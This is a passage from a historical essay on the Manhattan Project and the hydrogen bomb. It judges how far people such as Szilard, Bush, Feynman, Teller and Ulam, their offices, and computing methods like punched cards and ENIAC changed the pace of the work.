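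The outbreak of war kept Sachs from seeing Roosevelt until October 11, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Sachs then gave his own summary instead of presenting the letter, and Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action!" In Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Zachary Lerangis thinks it quite possible that Roosevelt never read the letter.

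The action was a small Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and had spent some forty years in federal research. At its first meeting, on October 21, the Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The committee promised them $6,000, largely for graphite, but did not pay it until the following spring. In June 1940 Briggs called together a group of physicists to advise the committee, but dissolved the group at its first meeting. He explained that if the money produced no results, Congress might ask why the government had listened to people who were not long-standing American citizens. Szilard wrote that this halted American uranium work for six months.

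Even so, Szilard achieved more with Einstein's letter than he could alone. On October 16, five days before the committee met, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. The company had been expecting Fermi and turned Szilard down. Szilard had the same physics to offer at both meetings, but only the government had heard from Einstein first. The comparison is rough, because a company has to answer to its shareholders and the government had to worry about Germany.

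### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The committee still had no reason to think that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and only the rare uranium-235 fissions readily. Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles* that nobody had separated such heavy isotopes on a large scale, so in 1940 a bomb seemed far-fetched.

Early that year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked how much uranium-235 a bomb would need if somebody managed to separate it, and concluded that the amount was small enough to be practical. Their memorandum, which *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) reproduces, introduced this as a possibility that "seems to have been overlooked in these earlier discussions". They had built nothing and had done only modest calculations, but a project that had seemed hopeless now looked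 like one a rich country could attempt.

It is hard to tell how rare this insight was. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known theorist, had seen by September 1939 that separated uranium-235 might serve as an explosive. In the United States, secrecy kept the relevant people apart. Harold Urey, who was working on separation, had orders not to discuss large-scale production of uranium-235 with Fermi or Szilard. As a result, Szilard wrote, "we failed to put two and two together". Wellerstein traces the project's secrecy back to Szilard's own campaign of 1939. The Americans' failure to reach the same conclusion for more than a year is therefore poor evidence that it required exceptional minds.

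Frisch and Peierls had no standing with the British government, but Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed their department, did. Dalitz (2001), in *Marcus Laurence Elwin 'Mark' Oliphant*, records that Oliphant took their memorandum to higher authority at once. He went to Tizard, whose letter had helped Power Jets find investors. By the middle of 1940 a committee code-named MAUD was studying whether a bomb was feasible. Its chairman was G. P. Thomson, one of the physicists who had shown no enthusiasm when Szilard told them about chain reactions several years earlier. Thomson now had the discovery of fission and a definite estimate to work from. His committee took fifteen months to check the idea, and its reports reached Washington in July 1941 (*The atomic bomb*, 2026). The committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and thought one could be ready in about two years.

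### From Briggs's safe to the President

By then Briggs reported to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had been vice-president of MIT before moving to Washington to run a research foundation. In June 1940 Bush took less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the Uranium Committee. A year later he became head of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, ran the research committee under him.

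The British sent the MAUD findings to Briggs and heard nothing. Oliphant visited the United States in August 1941 and went to find out why. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) quotes his complaint that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Dalitz attributes this to the United States not being at war.

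Most of the physicists Oliphant spoke to thought atomic bombs improbable. In September he approached his friend Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, and summarised the report for him in front of Robert Oppenheimer, who knew nothing of the project. Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, concludes that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules to speed up collaboration between the two countries. Lawrence passed the information to Conant and to Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist who was reviewing the uranium programme for the National Academy of Sciences.

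Bush met Roosevelt on October 9. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether the country could build a bomb and what it would cost, but to come back to him before starting production. Compton's committee confirmed the main British conclusions on November 6, and Bush forwarded its findings to Roosevelt three weeks later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, records that Conant announced an "all out" effort on December 6, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

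The message had waited at most of the desks it crossed:

| What was waiting | Who had it | From | Until | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | Szilard, then Sachs | August 2, 1939 | October 11, 1939 | 10 weeks |
| The first $6,000 | Briggs's committee | October 21, 1939 | spring 1940 | about 6 months |
| The MAUD findings | Briggs | June or July 1941 | August 1941 | 1 to 2 months |
| A draft of the MAUD report | Bush and Conant | mid-July 1941 | October 9, 1941 | 12 weeks |
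| Bush's request to go ahead | Roosevelt | October 9, 1941 | October 9, 1941 | none |
| Compton's findings | Roosevelt | November 27, 1941 | January 19, 1942 | 8 weeks |

The last wait did little harm, because Bush kept working while Roosevelt considered the findings. The draft that Bush and Conant held matters more, because it complicates the story of the safe. Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner* reports that their London office had sent it to them within days of July 11, so Briggs's superiors had the findings even though he kept them from his committee.

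Accounts differ on what Bush did next. According to Atomic Archive, he and Conant immediately strengthened the Uranium Committee and asked Compton for another review. Lerangis writes that Bush disregarded the draft because it was unofficial, and went to Roosevelt only when the report reached him through official channels months later. These accounts could both be true, since Bush may have been willing to order a review based on a draft but not to take a draft to the President. Bush would have received the official report even if Oliphant had not gone to Berkeley, so the visit can hardly have saved more than a few months. Its main effect was probably to win over Lawrence, Compton and Conant before Bush needed their advice.

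Bush and Conant had put off other advocates earlier in the year. When a scientist in England urged Conant to speed up fission research, Conant ended the conversation because the complaint had not come through official channels. When Lawrence pressed the same case, Bush told him "I was running the show", and that he could work through the committee or be "utterly on the outside". Lerangis partly defends this response, because Bush was sifting a flood of proposals that all claimed to be critical to the war and could not run a large organisation if people bypassed it to change its policy. But Bush also made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, which soon brought money for plutonium research at Berkeley, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* relates.

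About eighteen months passed between the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt, and the MAUD committee's work took fifteen of those months. Perfect advocacy in Washington after July 1941 could have saved about three months. Earlier advocacy might have saved more, because the British had also sent the memorandum to Washington, where nobody circulated it, and Americans had been in touch with the MAUD committee since the autumn of 1940.

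However, a bomb ready three months later might have come too late to use. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and that spring James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, thought the war would be over in about six months.

### Whether the Einstein letter mattered

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that "there is no doubt that the Einstein-Szilard letter was vital". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that it changed the date of the bomb much, if at all. He points out that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. If things had stayed there, the United States would probably not have had one by the summer of 1945. The push came from the British MAUD report, which did not depend on the letter. Another page from the museum also credits the MAUD report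 with getting the United States to take charge. Wellerstein also thinks that something like the Uranium Committee would have appeared without the letter, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, and certainly once Bush had set up his own committee in June 1940.

Events in other countries support him. Reed describes how a letter from the physicist Georg Joos to the German education ministry in April 1939 led to a conference on uranium that month. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote separately to the War Office the same month, and the army soon had its own programme. None of these writers was nearly as famous as Einstein. Germany's early start did not produce a bomb. On December 16, 1941, the German army decided to cut its funding for the work sharply, and a high-level meeting in Washington approved Bush's plans for a much larger effort.

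Szilard wrote that the American projects had low priority until the British pointed out that a bomb was a practical proposition. His account is worth taking seriously because it counts against the importance of his own letter.

The best case for the letter is the people and work that the committee supported. Wellerstein concedes that it may have engaged scientists who would otherwise have gone into other war work. The $6,000 also paid for graphite that Fermi used in measurements, an early step towards the first nuclear reactor, which he started up in December 1942. But Bush's committee took over within months of the money arriving, and soon gave Columbia $40,000. Without the letter, Fermi might have started several months later. That would not necessarily have delayed the Hiroshima bomb, the first that the United States used, because it contained separated uranium, and the reactors made plutonium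 for the Nagasaki bomb.

The historian Stanley Goldberg put the turning point earlier. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) quotes his claim that Bush made the decision in April 1941, three months before the MAUD report reached Washington. If so, Oliphant and the British mattered less than Wellerstein thinks. But if Bush had already decided, it is hard to see why he kept asking for reviews until November. His decision in April may have been that Briggs could not be left to handle uranium alone.

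According to Wellerstein, the letter is famous because the government inserted it into many early copies of its official report on the bomb, and because the support of a famous pacifist helped to justify having built the weapon.

Wellerstein told Grace that Bush was "probably the most important single person" in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a production programme. Comparing him with Briggs and Lawrence supports this. Briggs had an office and the British findings but did nothing with them, while Lawrence, despite his ability, Nobel Prize and strong convictions, could only complain to Bush. On the two questions for separating a person from a post, starting the project seems to have required both Bush himself and the office he held.

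Bush had also created the office. He left MIT because he expected a war and thought the existing arrangements for military research were poor, then spent months winning over the Army, Congress and the White House. He was therefore skilled at politics before he had the power of the office. He might have acted sooner if he had known more nuclear physics, since he spent much of 1941 waiting for others to tell him whether a bomb would work.

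### Szilard in 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan, partly because he feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. As in 1939, he turned to Einstein, who signed a letter of introduction on March 25, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him why he needed it. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for May 8, but President Roosevelt died on April 12. Szilard knew nobody who could reach the new president, Harry Truman, so he looked for someone on the project from Truman's part of Missouri. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read his memorandum and sent him to see Byrnes in South Carolina.

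The meeting went badly. Szilard argued that testing or using the bomb would reveal its existence before the government had decided how to deal with the consequences. Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars, and that a show of American strength might make the Soviet Union more manageable. He later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking "made an unfavorable impression on me". On the way to the station, Szilard thought the world might be much better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics.

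In July Szilard organised a petition to President Truman, and 70 people signed the final version. Some of his colleagues insisted on sending it through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on July 24, and Nichols delivered it the next day to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves kept it for a week before sending it to the secretary of war's office, where an assistant filed it. Truman was then at the Potsdam conference in Germany. He was sailing home and had not seen the petition when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6.

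Palladium's Lerangis and the analyst Samo Burja have argued that the only reliable way to influence such decisions is to be the person who makes them. In his essay on Szilard, Lerangis writes that "genius, technical expertise, and access do not guarantee that decision-makers will listen." The success of 1939 is compatible with this, since an adviser may persuade a president once without being able to count on doing it again.

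One reply is that Szilard's task was harder in 1945. In 1939 he wanted official support and a few thousand dollars for research that interfered with nobody's plans. In 1945 he was asking a government at war not to use a weapon it had spent two billion dollars on. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought the military had made up its mind well before the petition. Szilard also had Einstein's name behind him both times, so a loss of prestige cannot explain the different outcomes.

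The scientists with official positions also disagreed with Szilard. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton sat on the panel that advised the government on using the bomb, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Even if Szilard had been on the panel, they might have outvoted him.

Bush's experience after the bomb was built also suggests that the task mattered. He lobbied the secretary of war hard for international control of atomic weapons, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. He had far better access than Szilard, but he failed too. Lerangis could fairly answer that this decision was Truman's, not Bush's. But if Bush's position was not enough, the thesis implies that almost nobody except presidents has reliable influence over the largest decisions.

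Szilard did succeed once without holding any office. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department tried to get a bill on atomic energy through Congress after a single day of hearings. Szilard leaked the plan to a Chicago newspaper and went to Washington to lobby against the bill with the physicist Edward Condon. They relied on Bob Lamb, a trade union adviser who knew Congress very well and chose which members they should see. This time Szilard had expert political help and many legislators to approach, so one man's dislike of him could not stop him. Congress eventually put atomic energy under civilian control. Groves was angry and suspected that Szilard had written the act.

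## Calculation at Los Alamos: hand computers, punched cards and ENIAC

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and its scientists had about two years to design a bomb. The materials were too scarce for trial and error, so they had to calculate how each proposed design would behave. Because the equations had no exact solutions, this meant working out numbers step by step, with thousands of mostly easy additions and multiplications.

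### Dividing a calculation among people

At that time a "computer" was usually a person. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how two young physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, ordered electromechanical desk calculators and set up a group to operate them. The first dozen or so computers were volunteers, many married to the laboratory's scientists. The group eventually grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps.

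Mary Frankel, the first supervisor, broke each problem into single operations and wrote them on a form for the hand computers to follow. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives the example of finding the midpoint of two numbers, c = (a + b)/2. The form had one row for where to find a, another for where to find b, a third for adding them, and a fourth for dividing by two. Five or six people could work on different parts of a problem at once, and most problems took from part of a day to a few days. The group did important calculations twice to catch mistakes.

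Don Flanders, a mathematician who took over in late summer, had the whole group use the fastest model of calculator and designed better forms. The calculators often broke down, and sending them away for repair held up the work until two physicists, Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis, started mending them. Even so, by late 1943 the group could not keep up with the hardest problems, and the laboratory had too little housing to hire many more people.

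### Dividing it among machines

Dana Mitchell, who ran procurement, suggested using IBM's punched-card accounting machines. Businesses used them for sales and personnel records, and Mitchell had seen astronomers at Columbia University use them to calculate orbits. He thought they could cut a calculation from many months to a few weeks. The machines arrived on April 4, 1944.

Each machine did a few simple things, such as multiplying, adding or sorting. A deck of cards held the state of the simulated device at one instant. Operators carried the deck from machine to machine, through about a dozen steps, to get the device's state at the next instant, and then began again. Programmers set up a machine by rewiring its plugboard. In Archer's example, finding a midpoint took 11 operations on three machines, plus carrying the cards between them. The standard multiplier could not divide, so it halved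 the sum by multiplying by 0.5.

Several things limited the rate. Each cycle needed the results of the one before, so more machines would not have allowed later cycles to start early. With only one deck in the room, most of the machines stood idle at any moment. Dust from the unpaved roads made the electrical relays stick, which caused errors. Some steps were too complicated for the machines, so the hand computers did them. Skilled staff were also scarce. Naomi Livesay, the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines, had arrived in February for a different job, which no longer existed. She designed the plugboard programs and trained the operators.

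Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure with human computers. Each person did one operation, such as multiplying, adding or cubing, and passed the result along on an index card. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that this was far faster than having each person do every step, and matched the speed they expected from the machines. He later raced the hand computers against the machines, and the two were nearly level for two days before the people began to tire.

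Reorganising the work therefore brought people up to the speed of the machines without any new equipment. The machines' main advantage was that they could run day and night, since three shifts produce three times as much as one at the same speed. They saved little labour, because they needed about twenty operators, nearly as many people as the hand-computing group.

### Checking Feynman's figures

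According to Feynman, the machine group completed only three problems in its first nine months, for two reasons. Frankel, who was running it, had what Feynman called the "computer disease". He was working out how to make a machine print tables that the laboratory already had, and not supervising anybody. The other reason was that the operators, mostly soldiers with technical training, did not know what their numbers meant.

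In January 1945 the laboratory moved Frankel to other work, and Feynman began supervising the calculations. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission from the security officers for Feynman to tell the operators what they were working on. Feynman remembered a "complete transformation". The operators began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. They finished nine problems in three months, which on these figures was a ninefold increase in output.

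The archival histories confirm the improvement but not its size:

| Period | Feynman | Lewis and Archer |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 1944 | 3 problems in nine months | 8 problems |
| January–March 1945 | no figure | at most 5, none of them in March |
| April–July 1945 | 9 problems in three months | 12 problems in four months |

Feynman's later figure is right, since both accounts give three problems a month, but his earlier figure is much too low. The group finished between 8 and 13 problems in its first twelve months, depending on how many of the 17 that Lewis counts for 1945 came before April. The rate therefore rose by a factor of about three to four and a half. Even this may slightly overstate the effect of the new methods, because some of the work on the problems finished in April had presumably been done in March.

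The operators' best-known improvement was to run two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that fewer machines stood idle. Lewis writes that this helped cut the time needed for a problem from three months to about three weeks. The three-month figure is doubtful, because Archer writes that the first problem was finished in May 1944, less than two months after the machines arrived. Three weeks is more plausible, because the group was finishing a problem about every ten days, so with two or three running at once, each would have taken roughly three weeks to a month.

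Shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945, the physicist Robert Christy asked for a calculation of the final design within about a month. Running several problems in parallel had raised the rate of output but could not speed up a single problem, so the operators cleared everything else off the machines. They also found a way to correct errors without stopping. An error spread only to neighbouring cards with each cycle, so they recalculated about ten cards around it separately while the full deck of fifty kept going. If the time for a cycle is proportional to the number of cards, the small deck completes five cycles for every one of the full deck, so an error found four cycles late could be corrected by the end of the next cycle. The operators worked out this method while Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death, and they finished the calculation on time.

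### Machines, management or talent

New machines explain little of the improvement in April 1945. The laboratory had ordered three special multipliers from IBM, which came into use in November 1944. All three could multiply three numbers together, and two could also divide. If they had been the main cause, output should have risen that winter, but the group finished nothing in March. Archer mentions no new equipment between March and July. The group may still have needed the better multipliers to reach its later rate.

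That leaves management as the most likely main cause, though it is hard to say which part of it mattered. Archer thinks Feynman probably briefed the operators in April, about three months after Frankel left, so changing the supervisor was not enough. Feynman's claim that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was" is probably too simple, because running three decks at once could triple output by itself if the machines had been idle most of the time. But the operators might never have thought of coloured cards if nobody had told them why speed mattered.

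The operators were also unusually able. The Army unit that supplied many of them averaged 133 on the Army's classification test, the highest score of any unit. Their ability had not changed since March, so it cannot account for the jump, but less able soldiers might have benefited less from the briefing. Many of the hand computers had degrees in mathematics or science and would have been a useful comparison, but nobody briefed them. One told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that she knew the work was connected with the war and asked no questions. Richard Hamming, later famous for his error-correcting codes, joined the machine group in April 1945, which is another complication.

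Popular accounts give more of the credit to Feynman. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits him with cutting the calculations from three months to under three weeks, although Feynman and Lewis both say that the operators devised many of the improvements. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, told Web of Stories that Feynman was far abler than everyone else in the division, though they were very able themselves. But for the briefing, somebody had to notice that the operators were bored and get permission to tell them a secret, which did not take exceptional physics. Feynman needed Oppenheimer's authority to get that permission. Frankel was clever enough to devise much of the system, but his interest in the machines later helped to slow it down.

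Extra computing capacity was not always useful. In May 1945 IBM opened a computing laboratory at Columbia, partly to help Los Alamos. Its staff completed two time steps a day on one set of equations and mailed the results to New Mexico. Los Alamos eventually stopped the work because its physicists could solve the equations faster analytically.

The wartime calculations affected the choice of design. Lewis writes that they helped to rule out the design the laboratory had concentrated on until late 1944, and gave encouraging results for an alternative Christy had proposed in September 1944. The July 1945 test confirmed those results.

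### Ulam, Everett and ENIAC

The physicist Edward Teller had been working since 1942 on a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. His group soon found that his first design, known as the Super, was too complicated to calculate by hand. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised Los Alamos, had heard about ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, from one of its developers. The Army had paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells. According to Lewis, it could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours. Von Neumann arranged for its first large job to be a study of the Super, which began in December 1945 and used a million punched cards.

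The study settled very little. Fitzpatrick, in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, explains that ENIAC's memory was so small that the programmers had to leave out several physical effects and treat the problem in one dimension. They calculated only whether the device would ignite, not whether it would keep burning. ENIAC did other work for Los Alamos, including what Haigh, Priestley and Rope call the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation, in April 1948, which estimated a result from many random trials. But the full Super problem had to wait for bigger computers, which were years behind schedule.

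The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and early in 1950 President Truman told the government to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. These events made the ignition problem urgent at Los Alamos. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the laboratory, and his colleague C. J. Everett worked on it with slide rules and human computers, while von Neumann arranged for ENIAC to run the same problem. Teller compared the two efforts to a race between a tortoise and a hare. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes his recollection that Ulam's results were ready before the programmers had finished writing the machine's instructions. Teller concluded that in a real emergency "the mathematician still wins", provided he is really good.

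ENIAC's speed could not shorten the months of preparation, which were on the critical path. Ulam and Everett also had much less arithmetic to do because they simplified the problem. Von Neumann once estimated that a complete hand calculation of the Super would take 100 human computers four years. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory profile, Ulam disliked tedious calculation and became good at finding shortcuts.

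Both calculations indicated that the design would need far more of a scarce ingredient than Teller had assumed, and more than the country's reactors could produce. Teller (2008), in *Worries as John von Neumann confirms Ulam's calculations*, admitted that the earlier calculations had been "superficial", though he still thought Ulam's formulation less definite than it should have been. Neither calculation was a complete proof, but most people who examined the results accepted them.

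The laboratory now had good reason to drop the design it had been pursuing since the war, but it had no better design to replace it. The calculations had tested an existing proposal but had not produced a new one. Ulam and Teller found a different design in early 1951. The failure of the Super probably encouraged them to look for it, so calculation may have contributed indirectly.

### Whether computing was the bottleneck

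Fitzpatrick, a historian of technology, argues that the shortage of computing power held back the hydrogen bomb project. For years, physicists lacked the computers they needed to learn in any detail whether the Super would work. In May 1950 Teller wrote to von Neumann that the laboratory was in a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about it, and he blamed the lack of fast machines. Fitzpatrick also points out that the 1951 design was easier to calculate than the Super. Nobody fully calculated the Super until the late 1960s.

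She is right that certainty about the Super had to wait for better computers. ENIAC was limited more by its memory, which could not hold the whole problem, than by its speed. If a human computer works 2,000 hours a year, von Neumann's estimate comes to 800,000 hours of work, which ENIAC could in principle have done in about two weeks of continuous running.

It is less clear that computing delayed the hydrogen bomb itself. Ulam and Everett reached their discouraging answer with slide rules and desk calculators, which Los Alamos had owned since 1943. Somebody could have done a similar calculation years earlier if the government had thought it urgent, unless the work relied on measurements that nobody had yet made. Fitzpatrick's own thesis treats computing as one of several obstacles, and its chapter *Making Light of the Light Elements* is mostly about another, the shortage of nuclear materials.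 The Soviet Union developed its hydrogen bomb without high-speed computers. Rejecting the Super in 1946 would have brought the weapon forward only if someone had then thought of a better idea sooner, and having better computers would not have ensured that.

### Von Neumann's mental arithmetic

Von Neumann is sometimes described as a human computer himself. In the best-known story, someone asks him how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two approaching trains. He answers at once and says he added up the infinite series instead of using a quicker method. Friends also told stories of him beating colleagues who were using slide rules or desk calculators.

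Such stories are weak evidence of what von Neumann contributed to a project. His admirers repeated them because they were remarkable, usually without recording the problem or how long he took to solve it. Feynman's talk shows how inaccurate memory can become after thirty years, even for someone who was in charge of the work. The problems in the stories are also tiny compared with the Super calculation. Von Neumann's own estimate implies that it would have taken him four years alone, even if he had been a hundred times as fast as a trained human computer.

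A gift for mental arithmetic is more useful for judging roughly what an answer should be. Feynman once began telling Enrico Fermi the results of a calculation so elaborate that he could not explain them. Fermi stopped him, predicted how they would come out, and gave the reason. The story is a little more believable because Feynman told it at his own expense. Fermi predicted only the general form of the results, so somebody still had to calculate the numbers.

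Von Neumann clearly did not think he could do the laboratory's arithmetic in his head. He learned to wire the punched-card machines from Livesay and her assistant, Eleanor Ewing, and spent much of 1944 and 1945 searching the country for faster ones. His main contributions to the calculations were the numerical methods he devised and the machines he found to run them.

By then a project could order calculation from a supplier. In 1943 IBM had 10,000 tabulators out on lease, and when Los Alamos wanted a multiplier that could divide, Nelson went to see one of the company's vice-presidents, who agreed to build it. Calculation was the first of the five kinds of contribution that anyone could buy separately from the people who had always supplied it. The separation was incomplete, since the machines were of little use without Livesay and the operators. A new design still depended on someone thinking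 of it, but the laboratory could double its calculating capacity by ordering more machines.

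## The hydrogen bomb: an insight separated from its advocate and its managers

The idea that made the hydrogen bomb possible came in early 1951, more than a year after President Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead. Edward Teller had campaigned for that order, and he and Stanislaw Ulam later supplied the idea. A 23-year-old physicist did much to turn it into a design, and a manager whom Teller could hardly bear to work with got the device built. Because these contributions came from different people, mostly at different times, it is easier than usual to judge what each was worth.

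### An order without a design

Teller had not worked on the hydrogen bomb continuously. When Norris Bradbury succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos in 1945, he asked Teller to stay and lead the theoretical work, but Teller refused. According to a letter from Bradbury in Meade's *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (2018), Teller wanted the laboratory either to carry out twelve atomic bomb tests a year or to drop atomic bombs in favour of the hydrogen bomb. He left for Chicago in 1946, and in 1947 he himself suggested postponing work on the hydrogen bomb for two years.

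The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, gave Teller an opportunity to press for a faster programme. By October 10 he had sent Bradbury the names of 28 scientists to recruit, and Los Alamos took up his call with enthusiasm. In Washington the leading advocates were Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that now ran the weapons programme.

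The Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort on October 30. Oppenheimer chaired their committee, which included Enrico Fermi, the physicist Isidor Rabi and James Conant. In the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), the majority gave "the extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal" as its reason. In 1954 testimony reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed under questioning that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it. Fermi and Rabi wanted any American promise not to build the bomb to depend on the Soviet response.

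The scientists lost, although few groups of scientists have had more standing with a government. Strauss asked Admiral Sidney Souers, who ran the National Security Council's staff, whether Truman knew that a hydrogen bomb might be possible. Souers asked Truman, who replied, "No, but you tell Strauss to go to it and fast." Truman then asked three officials to advise him. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, opposed the bomb, and the secretary of defense supported it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, leaned towards it because he expected the Soviet Union to build one whatever the United States did, and thought the American public would not tolerate delay. On January 31, 1950, Truman cut Lilienthal's objections short and approved work on the bomb. General Omar Bradley, who had discussed the bomb with Truman three times that month, believed Truman had already made up his mind.

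Acheson's two reasons did not come from Teller, and Strauss got a quick hearing because of his office. Teller probably mattered most as an eminent physicist who was willing to say that the bomb could work while the official advisers opposed it. Without him the order might have come a little later, but the Soviet test would still have pushed Truman towards it.

In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that the Commission would continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". He had signed a recommendation that the Commission find out whether such a bomb was feasible. Truman ordered an all-out programme six weeks after the announcement, after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing Los Alamos secrets to the Soviet Union.

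At that point nobody knew how to build the weapon. Hans Bethe, who led theory at Los Alamos during the war, testified in 1954 that there had been "no clear technical program that could be followed" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Within months, a calculation by Ulam and Everett had discredited Teller's existing design, the Super, and a second by Ulam and Fermi made it look even less promising. Both calculations could have been done sooner, since Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the data for them had been available earlier (*The H-Bomb*, 1990). Richard Garwin, who designed an important measurement of the fuel's properties in 1951, said that it too could have been made earlier, and suspected that "some people, maybe Teller" had been happier with optimistic figures.

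If somebody had done this work in 1949, Lilienthal could have told Truman that the only design under serious study would probably fail. Truman might still have approved the programme, since Acheson's reasons would have applied to any design. But a technical mistake quite possibly helped to win that approval, and scientists in the programme later found a better idea.

### Two people and one idea

Ulam took the first step while thinking about how to use scarce material more efficiently in atomic bombs. His letters and later histories give dates for this ranging from December 1950 to February 1951. When he described the idea to Teller, Teller made an important change to it, and on March 9, 1951, they issued a joint report on the new two-stage approach. In April Teller worked out more of the theory with a younger colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann. The idea needed very little advocacy. In June the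 advisory committee that had opposed the Super met at Princeton with the Commission and the Los Alamos scientists, and they all favored going ahead quickly.

Teller and Ulam disliked each other and soon disagreed over who deserved the credit. Teller refused to sign a joint patent. He published a generous account in 1955, but in a statement he dictated in 1979, when he was seriously ill, he said he had known the solution before the middle of January 1951 and gave Ulam no credit for it. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) includes a 1962 letter in which Ulam complained to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission about a book of Teller's. Bradbury, who had quarrelled with Teller for years, wrote in private notes that if Teller was the father of the hydrogen bomb, then Ulam should get credit for "putting the gleam in his eye".

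Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, collected the opinions of scientists who had worked on the project and turned them into percentages. Chadwick, a senior manager at Los Alamos, admits that no professional historian would be foolish enough to do this. On average the scientists gave Teller 64% of the credit and Ulam 36%, with a spread of 30 points either way. Two of Teller's former students gave him all of it, and one Los Alamos colleague gave all of it to Ulam.

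If the design needed both Teller's and Ulam's steps, removing either man would have delayed the bomb until somebody else supplied the missing step, so dividing the credit between them more precisely would not show how long the delay would have been. By Teller's 1979 account, Ulam saved a few weeks at most. That account is hard to trust, because Teller gave it 28 years after the event and it was much less generous to Ulam than the one he gave after four years. Garwin thought Ulam had provoked Teller into doing a real calculation, and that Teller "then thought of something everyone should have known". If Garwin was right, several people at Los Alamos could have taken Teller's step once somebody had made them examine the problem.

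Bethe disagreed, and in his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) he described the discovery as a run of accidents. The laboratory had happened to choose one of three possible devices for a test in the spring of 1951, which set people thinking in a useful direction. Teller then made a bold extrapolation, and Ulam's invention came from outside the programme at the right moment. Bethe wrote that even a thorough investigation could have missed any of these steps. The calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and only "Teller's persistent belief" had kept the search going. Bethe also thought that harder work would probably not have produced the invention sooner.

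Bethe was writing to rebut complaints that the programme had been slow, so it suited him to describe the discovery as something nobody could have hurried. His praise for Teller is more convincing, because Teller was the main person complaining. Even if Bethe was right about hard work, greater ability might still have made a difference. People working on different problems at Los Alamos already knew most of the ingredients, and a more intelligent physicist might have connected them without a lucky choice of test device. The idea is therefore a strong candidate for a contribution that would grow with individual intelligence, although the record cannot show by how much.

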